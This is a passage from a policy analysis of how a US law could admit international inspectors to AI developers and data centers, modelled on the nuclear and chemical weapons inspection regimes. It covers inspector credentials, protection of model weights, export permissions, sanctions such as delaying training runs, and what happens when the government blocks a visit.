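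Companies could also try to stay below the licensing threshold by dividing their work. Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of about 5,000 chips each might carry out a large training run together. The threshold would need to apply to the total computing power a company controls, including chips it rents and chips its subsidiaries own.

### Clauses for a combined law

Most of the necessary clauses have a precedent in the nuclear or chemical rules:

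1. *Inspector credentials.* The US agency confirms each inspector's identity and dates, and the company admits nobody else. The government may object to individual inspectors, but not to so many that the international body cannot form a team.
2. *National escorts.* A US official accompanies the team throughout. If no escort appears, the agency must send a replacement within a fixed time, so that a staffing problem cannot cancel the visit.
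3. *Notice.* The 2006 nuclear law, as CounselStack reproduces it, requires the notice to give the purpose of the visit, the basis for choosing the site, the planned activities, the dates and the inspectors' names. An AI law could use the same list.
4. *Inspection plans.* The government and the international body agree on a plan for each licensed developer and data center, after the company has commented.
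5. *Protection of model weights.* Inspectors may not copy or remove weights, source code or training data. They run tests on computers that both sides control, and take away only the results.
6. *Classified work.* The NRC's *Access by representatives of the International Atomic Energy Agency* makes nuclear companies show relevant classified information to inspectors who have written authorization from the agency. A developer with military contracts would need a similar rule.
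7. *Leaks.* Inspectors who reveal secrets face criminal penalties, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes for the staff who verify its draft treaty. The company can also claim compensation from the US government. Under the U.S. Code, the Court of Federal Claims hears such claims when OPCW staff take property.
8. *Consent and warrants.* Unlicensed owners may refuse until a judge issues a warrant. The law specifies which kind of warrant each type of visit needs.
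9. *Export permission.* Companies may show inspectors controlled technology without applying for an export license each time.

If the rule on model weights kept Alder's code and weights in the United States, the trusted computers used for reruns would have to be there too, and other governments might not trust machines on American soil. Harack and colleagues consider a neutral data center that all sides can verify, but a ban like the one on sending chemical samples abroad would keep Alder's code and weights out of any such center in another country. Negotiators would have to settle this before Congress wrote the clause.

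### Showing controlled technology to foreign inspectors

A foreign inspector's visit can count as an export, so companies would need permission to show their technology. The Commerce Department has solved this for chemical inspections. Its rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, makes an exception for technology that foreign members of an OPCW team learn about by looking at American equipment or hearing it explained.

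The IAEA exception in the same section is narrower. It covers goods and software sent to the agency for official use, but not what its inspectors see and hear on a visit. Neither exception mentions an AI body. Congress should probably copy the chemical version, because AI inspectors would learn mostly by reading, watching and asking questions.

The chemical exception applies only if business information stays confidential, and it does not cover samples that inspectors collect in the United States. The nuclear rules, however, let companies export samples without a license, under the NRC's *Export of IAEA safeguards samples* section. An AI law could use both approaches, keeping weights and source code in the country while letting hashes and test results leave, since they reveal much less.

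The chemical exception also requires further permission before nationals of countries that the United States lists as supporters of terrorism can use certain high-powered computers. China is not on that list, so Congress would have to decide separately what Chinese inspectors could see. Congress should also put the export permission in the statute, because otherwise the Commerce Department could withdraw it by changing its own rules. The permission would make it lawful for Alder to show inspectors its technology, but only its license or a warrant could require it to do so.

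### Whether anyone would revoke a license

A common doubt about licensing is that revocation is too drastic to be a credible threat. The government might use Alder's models itself, or fear that closing the company would help a foreign competitor. Alder's managers would know this and might risk refusing an inspectors' visit.

The doubt is reasonable, but the NRC has milder sanctions, and an AI law could add others. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared require an authority's approval before a training run. An agency with that power could delay Alder's next large run until the inspectors had finished. The delay would hurt Alder in a competitive industry, but its customers could keep using its existing models.

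Fines could also rise with a company's revenue, as they do under the European Union's AI Act. Congress could also let the Commerce Department restrict foreign sales by AI developers that refuse inspections. The executive order that carried out the 1998 Act gives the department a similar power to suspend or revoke export privileges, although that power comes from a section on chemical weapons crimes, not refused inspections.

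### If the US government blocks the visit

Under either model, the government can stop an inspection that the company would have accepted. The NRC can decline to approve an IAEA visit, and the President can deny an OPCW inspection. The Commerce Department could also decide not to ask for a warrant, which the international body cannot apply for itself.

Combining the models would not change this, because both give the government power over companies and not the reverse. A President determined to keep inspectors out could still do so, but Congress could make a refusal harder to hide. The law could give the agency 24 hours to approve or deny a request, allow only the President to deny one, and require any denial to come with written reasons, an offer of other evidence, and a report to Congress.

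Baker and colleagues point out that the agreement itself could define a refusal to cooperate as a violation, so that other countries would not have to prove what was inside the building. If the United States blocked a visit to Alder, China could lawfully suspend visits to its own developers, provided the agreement allowed that response.
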